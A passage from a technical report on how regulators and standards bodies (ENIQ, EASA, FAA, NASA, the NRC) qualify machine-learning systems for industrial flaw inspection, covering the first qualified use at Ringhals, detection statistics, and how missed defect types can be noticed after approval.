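Crediting an unseen defect type with ten imaginary hits would give a lower bound of 76%, but that figure would rest entirely on the experts' opinion because there are no real trials. Such opinions can be wrong, as when Pratt & Whitney's engineers had reasons to believe that no drilling damage would remain in the Pensacola hub.

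## What regulators and standards bodies accept

For the most dangerous parts, an independent body or a regulator judges whether a validation test is good enough. The nuclear industry has the most detailed rules for judging tests in which a machine-learning model reads the data. They call for a model that no longer changes, a test on flaws its developers have never seen, and a list of the defects that the inspection has to find. Neither the nuclear nor the aviation rules set a detection rate for defects missing from the list.

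### How European nuclear plants qualify an inspection

ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, publishes a general method that each country adapts to its own laws. The current version is Issue 5, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), which came out in April. In outline, it works like this:

1. The plant operator specifies the component, the types, sizes and positions of the defects to find, and the performance required.
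2. The operator or an inspection company writes the inspection procedure and a technical justification, a file of all the evidence that the procedure works. The evidence can include physics, computer models, laboratory studies and experience from other plants.
3. A qualification body assesses the file and decides which trials on test pieces are necessary. The body can be an outside organisation, an independent part of the utility or a panel set up for the occasion.
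4. The inspectors and their equipment go through the trials. In an open trial they know where the flaws are, and in a blind trial they don't.
5. The qualification body issues a certificate that states any limitations. If the law requires qualification, the regulator still has to approve the inspection, using the certificate as evidence.

ENIQ accepts that trials alone often can't show that an inspection finds every defect it should, because that would require too many test flaws. The trials show that the system found certain flaws, and the technical justification explains why it would have found the others too. Gandossi and Simola's imaginary trials, described in the previous section, are a way to quantify that explanation.

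The explanation is harder to give for a neural network. An engineer can often calculate how strong an echo a crack will return at a given depth and angle, but cannot use physics to predict whether a network will flag that echo.

### Four roles for a model

ENIQ addressed this problem in its Recommended Practice 13, or RP13. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes four ways to use a model, according to how much a person still examines:

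| Role of the model | What a person examines | What needs qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second check | All the data, before and independently of the model | Arguably nothing, unless the model's results influence the person |
| Alerts | All the data, with the model's marks on it | The model, because its marks influence the person |
| Screening | Only the areas that the model flags | Detection and location above all, plus any description or sizing that the person sees |
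| Full automation | Nothing | Detection, location, description and sizing |

Screening needs the most care of the three roles that keep a person involved, because nobody looks at the areas the model passes. It also saves the most time.

ENIQ concludes that "qualification is necessary no matter how a ML model is used", even if the model only provides a second check after a person has done the full analysis. It worries that the two analyses may not be independent in practice.

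The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States uses a different criterion for which models need qualification. EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for utilities, says that a model used only as a backup does not need it. A 2022 EPRI brief says the same of models that a utility uses to oversee its inspectors, and calls for qualification only when a model's results count towards the required examination.

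EPRI's rule is easier to follow, and it lets plants gain experience with a model before they depend on it. It is safe as long as analysts record their verdicts before they see the model's and don't become less careful because they know a second check is coming. Plants can easily enforce the first condition but not the second, which is a good reason for ENIQ's caution.

### A frozen model and three sets of data

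RP13 requires builders to stop all learning before qualification, so that the plant uses exactly the software that passed. The frozen model then counts as versioned software. The qualification file has to cover the choice of algorithm and its possible failure modes, the software version and the training data, but ENIQ doesn't expect it to justify each of a network's millions of internal parameters.

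A plant can still benefit from new data. ENIQ outlines a scheme for this, outside the scope of RP13, in which the qualified model M1 does the inspections while a second model, M2, learns from the data they produce. Nobody may use M2's results until M2 has itself been qualified as the next version.

Developers train the model on one set of data, monitor its training with a second, and reserve a third, the qualification data, for the final assessment. The training data should contain representative examples of both flaws and clean metal, and developers have to declare any simulated or altered images. Physical reasoning can help justify their use, for example by explaining why a simulated echo should resemble a real one.

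ENIQ also asks how much the results depend on the particular training data. A builder can find out by training several versions on different portions of the data and comparing their results. The request is sensible because the results of Deng's best detector varied widely from one division of the good images to another.

RP13's advice covers supervised models, which learn from labelled flaws. ENIQ chose them because they fit most easily into the existing method. RP13 mentions that other models could flag suspicious signals without labelled flaws, but gives no separate advice on qualifying them. Builders therefore have the least guidance for the models best suited to unseen defect types. A detector like PatchCore could still follow most of the steps for supervised models, since engineers can freeze its memory bank and put it through a blind trial.

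### The blind trial

In a conventional qualification, open trials test the procedure and blind trials test the people who carry it out. When a model does much of the analysis, ENIQ considers this distinction less useful, and RP13 recommends a single blind trial for both purposes. The model's developers must know nothing about the test data in advance.

The 2026 methodology describes how to keep a trial blind. The qualification body hides the identification marks on the test pieces, locks the pieces away between trials and has someone watch throughout. It can't use pieces that inspectors have practised on. ENIQ asks for particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory, since data could leave the site with it. This matters more for a model than for a person, because a developer with a copy of the data could train the next version on all the flaws in it, while an inspector may remember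 a few from a past trial.

RP13 gives 100% detection of flaws at or above the target size as an example of a pass mark, which can be combined with limits on errors in size and position. Meeting this mark can be weaker evidence than the 90% in an a90/95 if the trial contains few flaws. Finding ten out of ten, for example, gives a lower confidence bound of only 74%. In a small trial, most of the confidence has to come from the technical justification.

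The trial can also include flaws smaller than the target, which the model is allowed to miss. Results on these flaws help show how much margin the model has if conditions at the plant are worse than in the trial. If the target is 3 mm, two models that find every 3 mm crack would both pass, but one that also finds most 2 mm cracks has some margin, while one that finds no 2.5 mm cracks has very little.

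Trials normally include worst-case defects, the ones physically hardest to detect, such as a crack tilted away from the sound beam. RP13 points out that a model may have its own worst cases, and suggests that these include flaw types under-represented in its training data. For example, if a model was trained on 500 cracks running around a pipe and eight running along it, the qualification body could include several lengthwise cracks in the trial, even if a human inspector would detect them easily.

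This suggestion is the closest RP13 comes to a test on unseen defect types. It is not mandatory, and it works only for types that someone has thought to list. ENIQ does warn that an overfitted model can fail on "unseen defects", but it means new examples rather than new types. A qualification body that wanted more could ask for the leave-one-type-out test described in the previous section, which RP13 does not include in its advice on trials.

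A builder can sometimes cite earlier evidence instead of running new trials if the model has already worked in a similar setting and its input data have not changed. The second condition is demanding, since the Oak Ridge network stopped detecting anything when researchers changed how they cropped the images.

### What Issue 5 leaves unresolved

The main text of the 2026 methodology doesn't cover machine learning. The list of recommended practices at the back includes a short entry describing RP13 as guidance for inspections that use machine-learning models. According to the revision history, RP13 is new to the list.

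The methodology's main text and RP13 differ in places. In the main text, open trials are still the preferred way to test procedures and equipment, separately from the people who use them, while RP13 recommends one blind trial. Neither document is binding, so a qualification body can choose either approach.

In an open trial, the inspection team has to explain every result in detail, which can expose a correct answer reached for a bad reason. A blind trial protects better against a model that has learned the test. A qualification body could get some of both benefits by running the trial blind, then going through each result before revealing where the flaws are. ENIQ mentions in a footnote that asking a team to explain its results at that point can be useful in open trials.

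Under the methodology, a procedure is also unsuitable for qualification if it does not describe its decision steps in full, because the result could then depend too much on one expert's experience. A neural network has no decision steps that can be written down in this way. RP13 addresses this by treating the frozen network as software. This resolves the concern about relying on one expert, since a frozen network gives the same answer whoever runs it, but the qualification body still can't read the reasons for the answer.

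A certificate for a procedure or its equipment can be valid indefinitely, while a person's certificate normally expires. The operator has to submit any technical change to the qualification body, and retraining a model would surely count as one. A change in the plant's components is less likely to prompt a review. ENIQ asks operators to update the file if experience on site differs from what the qualification showed, but someone has to notice the difference.

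### Defects that nobody can specify

The methodology sorts inspections into three defect situations, which are close to the three meanings of "rare defect" at the start of this report:

- In a specific situation, inspectors have already found the defect in a similar component. ENIQ's example is cracks beneath the inner lining of a reactor vessel.
- In a postulated situation, engineers have reason to expect a certain type, such as fatigue cracks, and work out its likely features from similar components.
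- In an unspecified situation, nobody has found a defect or identified a way for one to form, and the inspection is a general precaution.

ENIQ states that "no inspection qualification is possible" for the unspecified situation. Plants can still carry out such inspections, but the inspections cannot be certified.

This position creates a problem for a builder who adds an anomaly detector to a qualified classifier in the hope of catching unforeseen damage. Under RP13 the detector needs qualification too, because its marks will influence the analyst. The trial would measure how many false calls the detector adds and how well it finds the listed defects, at which it may be worse than the classifier. The builder would get no credit in qualification for the detector's main benefit, which is finding unforeseen damage.

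The list of postulated defects also depends on judgement. Before the Pensacola accident, Pratt & Whitney's engineers could have listed drilling damage as a defect for inspectors to find, but they expected none to remain in a finished hole. A qualification body working from their list would also have left drilling damage out of its tests.

### The first qualified use, at Ringhals

In early June 2025, the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden became the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing article *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Trueflaw, the Finnish company behind the three-crack network described earlier, developed the model with EPRI. Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the certificate.

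The certificate covers the ultrasonic inspection of reactor vessel head penetrations, which are openings in a reactor's thick steel lid for long tubes that let operators control the nuclear reaction. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) explains why this inspection suits automation. A lid has 60 to 80 penetrations, and their scans add up to about four miles of data, nearly all of it normal. By one estimate, the analysis takes 90 minutes per penetration, or 90 to 120 hours for the whole lid. People do this work in shifts while the reactor is shut down.

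In earlier field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data on average, or about 190 metres of a four-mile scan. The signs of a flaw might take up 6 mm, so almost everything the model flags is clean metal. Very low precision does no harm here, because analysts have 97% less data to read.

EPRI and Trueflaw trained the model on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with virtual flaws added, and then froze it. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told the journal that if the model kept changing in use, "qualification would be impossible".

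Swedish rules governed the test. As quoted in Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, they require inspections of the most important reactor components to use systems "qualified to reliably detect" and characterise defects. Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, wanted the model to screen all the data before an analyst saw any of it. Leif Esp, who worked on the project for EPRI, called this "kind of an aggressive first step".

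Sweden's process follows the traditional pattern of an open stage and a blind stage, not RP13's single trial. In the blind stage, the model first had to find every flaw in the test pieces by itself. After it did, analysts received the flagged areas, along with access to the rest of the data, and completed their own part of the test. Esp says everyone who took the test with the model passed.

Ringhals had no test pieces, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish qualification body assessed and approved them. EPRI therefore contributed to both the model and the test. That is acceptable if the developers kept the test pieces out of the model's development, and the journal mentions only field components and virtual flaws as training data. The journal doesn't give the number of flaws in the blind test, which a reader would need to calculate a lower confidence bound for the reported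 "100%".

Vattenfall used the system in two consecutive outages. At first the analysts didn't trust it and checked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage they relied on it from the start. Their check was worthwhile, but it could reveal a missed flaw only if the lid contained one. If the lid had no cracks, a model that never reported a crack would also have matched the analysts' findings. The blind test is much better evidence that the system can detect flaws than those first days in service are.

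The certificate doesn't cover other components. EPRI is working on models for welds between different metals and for the core shroud, a steel cylinder inside the reactor, and each would need its own qualification.

### A commercial system on American weld mock-ups

In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a less mature application. It tried Box, another Trueflaw system, on mock-ups of welds between different metals. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe, and a few were machined notches. The results are in the slides by Elen and colleagues that also contain the 0 out of 128 result cited at the start of the discussion of classifiers.

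The laboratory scanned the mock-ups using the procedure that had produced Box's training data. It left out cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed. An inspector with the highest certification compared each of the system's marks with the known flaws. The version that arrived in April 2025 had a detection rate of 92.5%, with three misses.

The slides also list a precision of 0.44 and a "false call probability" of 44%. It would be easy to conclude that 44% of the alarms were false, but the other figures don't allow that:

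- Three misses at a detection rate of 92.5% mean that the system found 37 of 40 flaws.
- At a precision of 44%, 37 real alarms mean about 84 alarms in total.
- About 47 of the 84 were therefore false, which is 56%.

The reported accuracy of 0.42 fits these counts, since 37 correct alarms out of 87 alarms and misses is about 0.42.

Elen and colleagues define false call probability as the likelihood that the system will identify flaws incorrectly, but they don't give a denominator. Most tests would use the number of clean places examined. The team says it didn't count these because Box marks spots in a scan instead of judging one region at a time. The 44% may be the precision under another name or a separate rate with an unstated denominator. The ratio of 47 false alarms to 37 correct ones is safer to use.

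An analyst would see more marks than that, because Box often marks one flaw several times and the laboratory discarded the repeats without counting them as false calls. In one example, the system made six marks on a scan with two flaws. Two of the marks counted as detections, three were repeats and one had no size.

A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. The slides say it arrived in June 2025, while a later poster, Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, says July. If it was tested on the same 40 flaws, finding all of them would give a lower confidence bound of 93%, enough to show 90% detection. The earlier version's test fell well short of that, because with three misses it would have needed at least 76 flaws to support the same claim.

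The second result could still be weaker evidence than it appears. Without the new number of false calls, nobody can tell whether the model had improved or its threshold had changed. And if Trueflaw had learned which flaws the April version missed, the second test on the mock-ups was not blind.

### Who will write the American rules

Inspectors at American nuclear plants already have to pass tests on sample parts. An August 2026 article in EPRI Journal traces this requirement to a period when ultrasonic inspections missed flaws that led to leaks. Regulators trusted the inspections so little that they came close to shutting plants down until owners repaired or replaced the components. Industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly set up a programme of training and tests, and the NRC later wanted formal rules for every reactor. The tests are now part of the American Society of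 Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code.

A model can be put through these tests as part of a procedure. EPRI says in its guide that inspection companies can now use its model for head penetrations in procedures they develop for ASME qualification. In June 2025, Elen and colleagues judged that machine-learning systems were nearly able to pass the tests.

Guidance written for AI is less settled. In slides from a September 2025 workshop, the NRC said that without guidance, neither an applicant nor an evaluator can easily tell whether an application is complete. It asked companies whether they would rather write the guidance themselves or have the NRC write it, and recommended that they talk to its staff before applying.

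By January 2026 the industry had started work on a protocol for qualifying AI. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a paper on developing one at the NRC's annual meeting with the industry on inspection, and the NRC agenda shows that the paper came from the industry. The NRC presented its own perspective on AI in inspection later the same day. An industry protocol would benefit from the industry's knowledge of the equipment, but the NRC would have to make sure that it tests for the failures that matter most, including those that are expensive to test for.

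### When an aviation tool can escape qualification

European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends them to implement the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and later to serve as a framework for all of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation.

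In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds highly automated systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). An industry standard for AI in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also planned for publication at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a June workshop on safety-critical software.

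EASA (2026) set out the most important principle for inspection in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Few useful inspection tools would avoid qualification under these terms. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 borescope images and an inspector examines the 300 it flags. Nobody has verified the other 9,700, which could include a missed crack. For the tool to avoid qualification, the inspector would have to examine all 10,000 images without being influenced by the model, so using it would save no time.

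EASA and ENIQ could also disagree about a model used purely as a second check. EASA's principle might exempt it, while ENIQ would still want it qualified. The word "independently" may explain the difference. EASA warns in the same paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so it too could want the model qualified whenever its result is likely to influence the inspector.

An earlier issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, includes a worked example of hypothetical portable equipment that looks for damage in thermal images of aircraft structures. Each version may be used only on the type of structure it was trained for, much as human inspectors hold qualifications for particular methods and structures. The inspector makes the final decision and signs for it. EASA recognises that a confident inspector may look less carefully at an area that the system has passed.

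The test in this example is based on the calibration of ordinary equipment. Aircraft makers already supply reference pieces with artificial defects, which inspectors use to adjust their instruments. Similarly, the user would train the model on a set of samples defined by the manufacturer and then show that it classifies all of them correctly.

That is a much weaker test than ENIQ's if the two steps use the same samples, as the description suggests. Adjusting an ultrasonic instrument changes a few settings, so a correct reading on the reference piece is good evidence that it will read other pieces correctly. A neural network can memorise its training samples and still fail on a new crack. EASA's glossary in the same document defines test data as independent of training data, so an applicant would be wise to follow that definition.

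EASA has not set a pass mark for handling unfamiliar defects. In its September paper, it suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how an operator would detect drifting data or unexpected behaviour after approval.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also sets out principles, not acceptance criteria. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, and favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. An engine maker that wants credit for an AI inspection of a fan hub would have to make its case under the existing rules for that part.

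### Spacecraft, X-rays, ships and medicines

The clearest numerical target is in NASA-STD-5009, NASA's standard for inspecting metal parts whose fracture could be catastrophic. The standard is built around 90% detection with 95% confidence, the target that the 29 out of 29 test is designed to demonstrate. This target applies only to the crack size and conditions in question, and an inspection that needs to find cracks smaller than the standard sizes requires its own demonstration.

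For digital X-ray inspection, ASTM (2021) publishes E3327, a guide to qualifying and controlling "assisted defect recognition", its term for software that helps find defects in the images. The guide refers to the Department of Defense handbook and related standards for probability-of-detection methods. A builder can therefore use the same curves and the same kinds of test flaw as for a human inspector.

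Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers development, validation and use. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, says that its advice does not replace any mandatory requirement and that qualified people and organisations remain responsible for the result.

Medicine makers face a related problem when cameras inspect vials for cracks or particles. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would add a section on AI to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines. The draft has much in common with ENIQ's approach. For critical uses, it allows only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out generative AI. Test data must be independent of training data, and people who have had access to the test data should not train the model.

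The draft requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, rather than setting a universal detection rate, so the manufacturer needs to know how well its present inspectors do. This standard is practical, but a model can meet it while missing a type of defect that the inspectors also miss.

The draft also calls for test data that cover rare variations as well as common ones, and suggests that a system mark a result as "undecided" when the model's confidence is very low. The "undecided" result would help with borderline cases of known defects, but not with a new defect type if the model classifies the part as good with high confidence.

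### The requirements side by side

| Rules | Who judges | Main evidence | Number to meet | Unseen defect types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENIQ method with RP13 | Qualification body, then the regulator if the law requires it | Technical justification and a blind trial of a frozen model | Set for each case, for example every flaw at or above the target size | Under-represented types may count as worst cases. No qualification if nobody can specify the defects |
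| Ringhals | Swedish Qualification Centre | Open and blind tests on mock-ups | Every flaw in the blind test | None beyond the specified defects |
| US nuclear inspection | Test administrators under the ASME code, overseen by the NRC | Performance on test pieces | Depends on the component and the test | AI guidance still in development in January 2026 |
| EASA | EASA or a national authority | Evidence in proportion to the risk, unless someone fully and independently verifies the output | None in general. In the 2024 example, all the manufacturer's samples | Questions about edge cases and about monitoring in use |
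| FAA roadmap | FAA | Existing safety rules, applied step by step | None specific to AI inspection | No specific test |
| NASA-STD-5009 | NASA | Standard crack sizes or a special demonstration | 90% detection with 95% confidence | None beyond the flaws specified |
| Draft Annex 22 (July 2025) | The manufacturer, subject to official inspection | Independent test data and a fixed model | At least as good as the process replaced | Rare variations in the test data, and an "undecided" result when confidence is very low |

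## Noticing a new kind of defect after approval

Once a system is in use, inspectors usually examine the parts it flags and send the rest on to assembly. A defect type that the model cannot recognise therefore does not appear in the inspection records until someone finds it another way.

### Why the records look too good

Suppose the factory from the earlier examples inspects another million parts. Again, 100 have familiar defects and the system flags 95 of them. Five more parts have overheated drill holes, a defect type absent from the training data, and the system passes all five. It has found 95 of 105 defects, or 90.5%.

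The factory's records, however, list only the 95 defects the system found, so the detection rate looks like 100%. If an assembly worker happens to notice one of the ten misses, the figure drops to 99%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it, because after ten million parts the factory would have 950 recorded defects and still no recorded misses.

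### Re-inspecting parts that passed

The direct remedy is to re-inspect a random sample of passed parts. In this factory, about one passed part in 100,000 is defective, so the factory would need to re-inspect about 300,000 passed parts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective part (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999).

Re-inspecting 300,000 parts at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours. A missed defect found this way might be a familiar kind, since only half of the misses are overheated holes. A 95% chance of finding an overheated hole would require about 600,000 re-inspections.

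A smaller audit of 10,000 parts has a 9.5% chance of finding any defect. If it finds none, the passed parts could still contain up to about 300 defects at 95% confidence, which would mean a detection rate as low as 24%, when the true rate is 90.5%. If it finds one, scaling up gives an estimate of 99 misses and a detection rate of 49%.

Random audits are much better at catching a sudden, common problem. If a worn tool damages 2% of a batch, re-inspecting 149 parts gives a 95% chance of finding an affected one. All these calculations hold only if the second inspection can reveal the defect, and looking at the same photograph again may not reveal it.

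Engineers can improve their chances of finding missed defects by choosing which parts to re-inspect. Suppose six of the ten missed defects are among the 10,000 passed parts with scores closest to the threshold. Re-inspecting all of those could find six defects, while a random 10,000 would contain 0.1 on average. But this method works only for defective parts that score near the threshold. The hypothetical classifier described earlier was 97% confident that a discoloured patch was good, so that part would score far from the threshold. Ranking the passed parts by a second model's score could find it, provided the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

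A different inspection method can reveal defects that no model could find in the original images. Cutting a part open and examining the metal under a microscope can reveal even more, but it destroys the part, so a maker of fan hubs might reserve it for scrapped parts and for hubs retired at the end of their permitted life, where any crack has had years to grow.

Later machining, assembly, overhaul and service also reveal missed defects at no extra inspection cost, but sometimes far too late, as at Pensacola. These findings are useful only if someone traces each defect back to the original inspection and records it as a miss.

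None of the targeted methods gives an unbiased detection rate, because they examine the parts most likely to be bad. A factory that wants both early discoveries and an unbiased rate also needs to inspect a random sample of parts.

### False calls as an early warning

ENIQ suggests watching the false-call rate closely. It argues that a model's performance should drop when incoming data differ from its training data, and that the drop will probably show first as extra false calls, because there are many more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw.

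Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 parts a week, one of them defective, with a false-call rate of 1%. It expects about 100 false calls a week, with a standard deviation of about 10 if they are independent. Then a new lamp raises the false-call rate to 1.5% and lowers the detection rate from 95% to 70%. False calls rise to about 150 the next week, five standard deviations above normal. The lower detection rate adds one unnoticed miss every four weeks.

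The warning fails if the model classifies the new defect as normal. Fifty overheated holes could pass in one week while the count stays at 100, because neither the good parts nor the camera has changed. The count can also fall when a system breaks, as the Oak Ridge network did after a change in cropping. Engineers should therefore investigate an unusually low count as well as a high one.

Even when a new defect triggers an alarm, inspectors may dismiss it. Ten dismissed alarms at the same spot on ten parts would be a good reason to try another inspection method, even if each one looked harmless by itself. The factory can notice this pattern only if it records where each alarm was and what the inspector saw there.

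### How rarity affects human reviewers

People can notice something odd without having a name for it, as the Volvo inspector did, but they miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that volunteers could search about 2,000 images in which tools were rare, far more than a radiologist has time for in an experiment. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

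Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experts in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. They added the cases over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during routine work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. The special session may also have had fewer distractions, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

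Filtering by a model makes defects less rare for the inspector, but not enough to remove the problem. In the million-part factory, 0.01% of all parts are defective, compared with about 0.9% of flagged parts. That is still close to the prevalence at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. If inspectors missed 30% of flagged defects, the combined detection rate for familiar defects would fall from 95% to 66.5%. The real loss could be smaller, because checking a marked spot is easier than searching a whole image.

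The rarity of each type matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An inspector who often sees pores could therefore still be poor at finding rare cracks.

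Experts can also overlook a target that nobody told them to expect. Wolfe's team put a picture of a gorilla into a stack of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for small white nodules. Only four reported the gorilla, which was large and black. This is a reason not to rely on people to notice new kinds of defect, even though the Volvo inspector's note supports keeping them involved.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

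Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, but did not reliably change their ability to distinguish targets from other things. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in reluctance, so the average increase is probably somewhat too high.

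Other experiments suggest that people miss rare targets because of haste and inattention. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people often knew a target was present but had already pressed the wrong button, and that they caught many of these mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most misses to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), based on an experiment with 60 people. A factory can act on both findings cheaply by adding an undo button and shortening inspection shifts, though neither study tested factory inspectors.

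*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered such images through the task. Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays without a measurable rise in false alarms.

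In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every test display contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved most, and detection of the other did not improve. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people inspected no more items than before, but looked first at those resembling the letter that appeared most often in the test displays, which may explain this pattern. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%.

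Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. A factory could insert images of known cracks in the same way, which should help inspectors find cracks and would measure how well they do. It probably wouldn't help them find overheated holes unless someone had thought to insert images of those too. Having a second inspector read the images may work just as well, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over double screening.

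Feedback can also do harm. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every image whether they had been right. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that what matters is how common targets seem. An inspector who repeatedly learns after an alarm that the part was good is getting feedback that makes defects seem rare, which can discourage reporting them.

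### Deferring to the model

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined two events for the NRC in which nuclear inspectors missed flaws while working without AI. At the Palisades plant, overreliance on previous reports appears to have contributed. At Shearon Harris, the researchers pointed to distraction and fatigue from long hours. They recommended independent double reading, a quiet room and finishing each analysis without interruption.

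EPRI argues that AI makes these remedies practical. According to its 2025 slides, assisted analysis takes two minutes per reactor-lid penetration instead of 90, so analysts can finish a whole lid in under three hours. Faster analysis should reduce fatigue, but the AI could make the Palisades problem worse, because the model's marks give analysts another earlier conclusion to rely on.

In experiments on measuring flaws with an automated aid, participants accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct results. Accepting an error is more dangerous when the model has marked nothing, because the analyst has nothing to disagree with. Stein (2026) writes in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that in such cases "silence is read as evidence". Stein is writing about the review of nuclear safety documents, so applying the point to scans is an analogy, but the analysts at Ringhals no longer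 read all the data once they trusted the model.

A plant could have analysts read a random 5% of the scans in full, without the model's marks, and record their verdicts before seeing its results. For a whole reactor lid, this would take about five or six hours. It would keep analysts in practice and provide the random audit of passed data.

### Feeding corrections back into the detector

Inspectors' decisions can become training data. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that makes specialised parts in small numbers. Inspectors there used to view each image in one program and type their decisions into a spreadsheet, which did not record where a defect was or why they had rejected the part. The new software highlights suspicious regions, and the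 inspector accepts, rejects or redraws each one. Finished inspections can then be used to train the next version of the model.

The team had good reason to want corrections. It tested 19 anomaly detectors on 1,224 images of reflective metal parts, divided into three groups by colour, and none was reliably good across all three. PatchCore's F1, averaged over good and defective parts, was 82% in one group and 50% in another, though the second figure is uncertain because that group had only ten defective test images.

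Szklarzewski and colleagues also suspected that some training images labelled "good" showed defective parts. They ran every detector on its own training images and sent any image that six or more detectors flagged to an expert. This method takes little effort and can find mislabelled parts, but it can miss the most harmful kind of defect, which the detectors have learned to treat as normal.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* describes a way for an inspector to correct PatchCore immediately. If the inspector marks an alarm as false, the software adds the part's patches to the memory bank of good examples. If the inspector reports a missed defect, the software deletes the stored patches closest to it. In tests that started with only ten good images per product, the corrections improved detection for 12 of 15 products and closed a median of 66% of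 the gap to a fully trained detector.

Correcting false alarms produced all of that gain, while correcting missed defects did almost nothing. One reason may be that editing the bank cannot separate a defect from good metal if the features don't, as in the earlier worked example with three stored patches. The hairline crack passed because it resembled the stored patch of smooth metal at (0, 0). Deleting that patch raises the crack's score to 2.01, but it also raises the score of perfectly smooth metal to 2.24, so every good part sets off the alarm. In a real bank, other smooth patches would remain and the crack would still pass.

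The experiment also used the true labels to simulate the inspector, so the software received feedback on every missed defect. In a factory, most of the feedback would be about false alarms. A single defective part in the bank can cause the software to miss similar ones later, so a second person should approve any addition.

### Updating a model that has to stay frozen

Approval requires a model that doesn't change, while a newly discovered defect is a reason to change it. The way out is to leave the approved version alone and prepare its successor separately, while another inspection method covers the gap. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

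1. **Contain the affected parts.** Engineers hold back every part that could share the cause, such as those made with the same drill or by the same supplier. The search should go back to the last part that a suitable method showed to be sound, which may be long before anyone noticed the problem. For parts already in service, the manufacturer and regulator decide whether to recall them.

2. **Re-inspect the stored images.** This is possible only if the factory kept images of the parts that passed. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* gives an idea of what to expect. Radiologists looked back at earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. The cancer was obvious in 22%, showed minimal signs in 32% and was not visible in 46%. They knew what they were looking for, which makes a sign easier to see. If people can't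 find the new defect in the stored images even with that advantage, the factory probably needs a different sensor, and it has to examine the parts themselves.

3. **Retrain a separate copy.** The new version learns from the new defect, with artificial examples if there are few real ones, while some real ones stay out of training for the test. ENIQ's scheme of a second model that learns alongside the qualified one fits here, with one precaution. If the second model treats every part that the first one passed as good, it will learn the first one's misses as examples of good metal.

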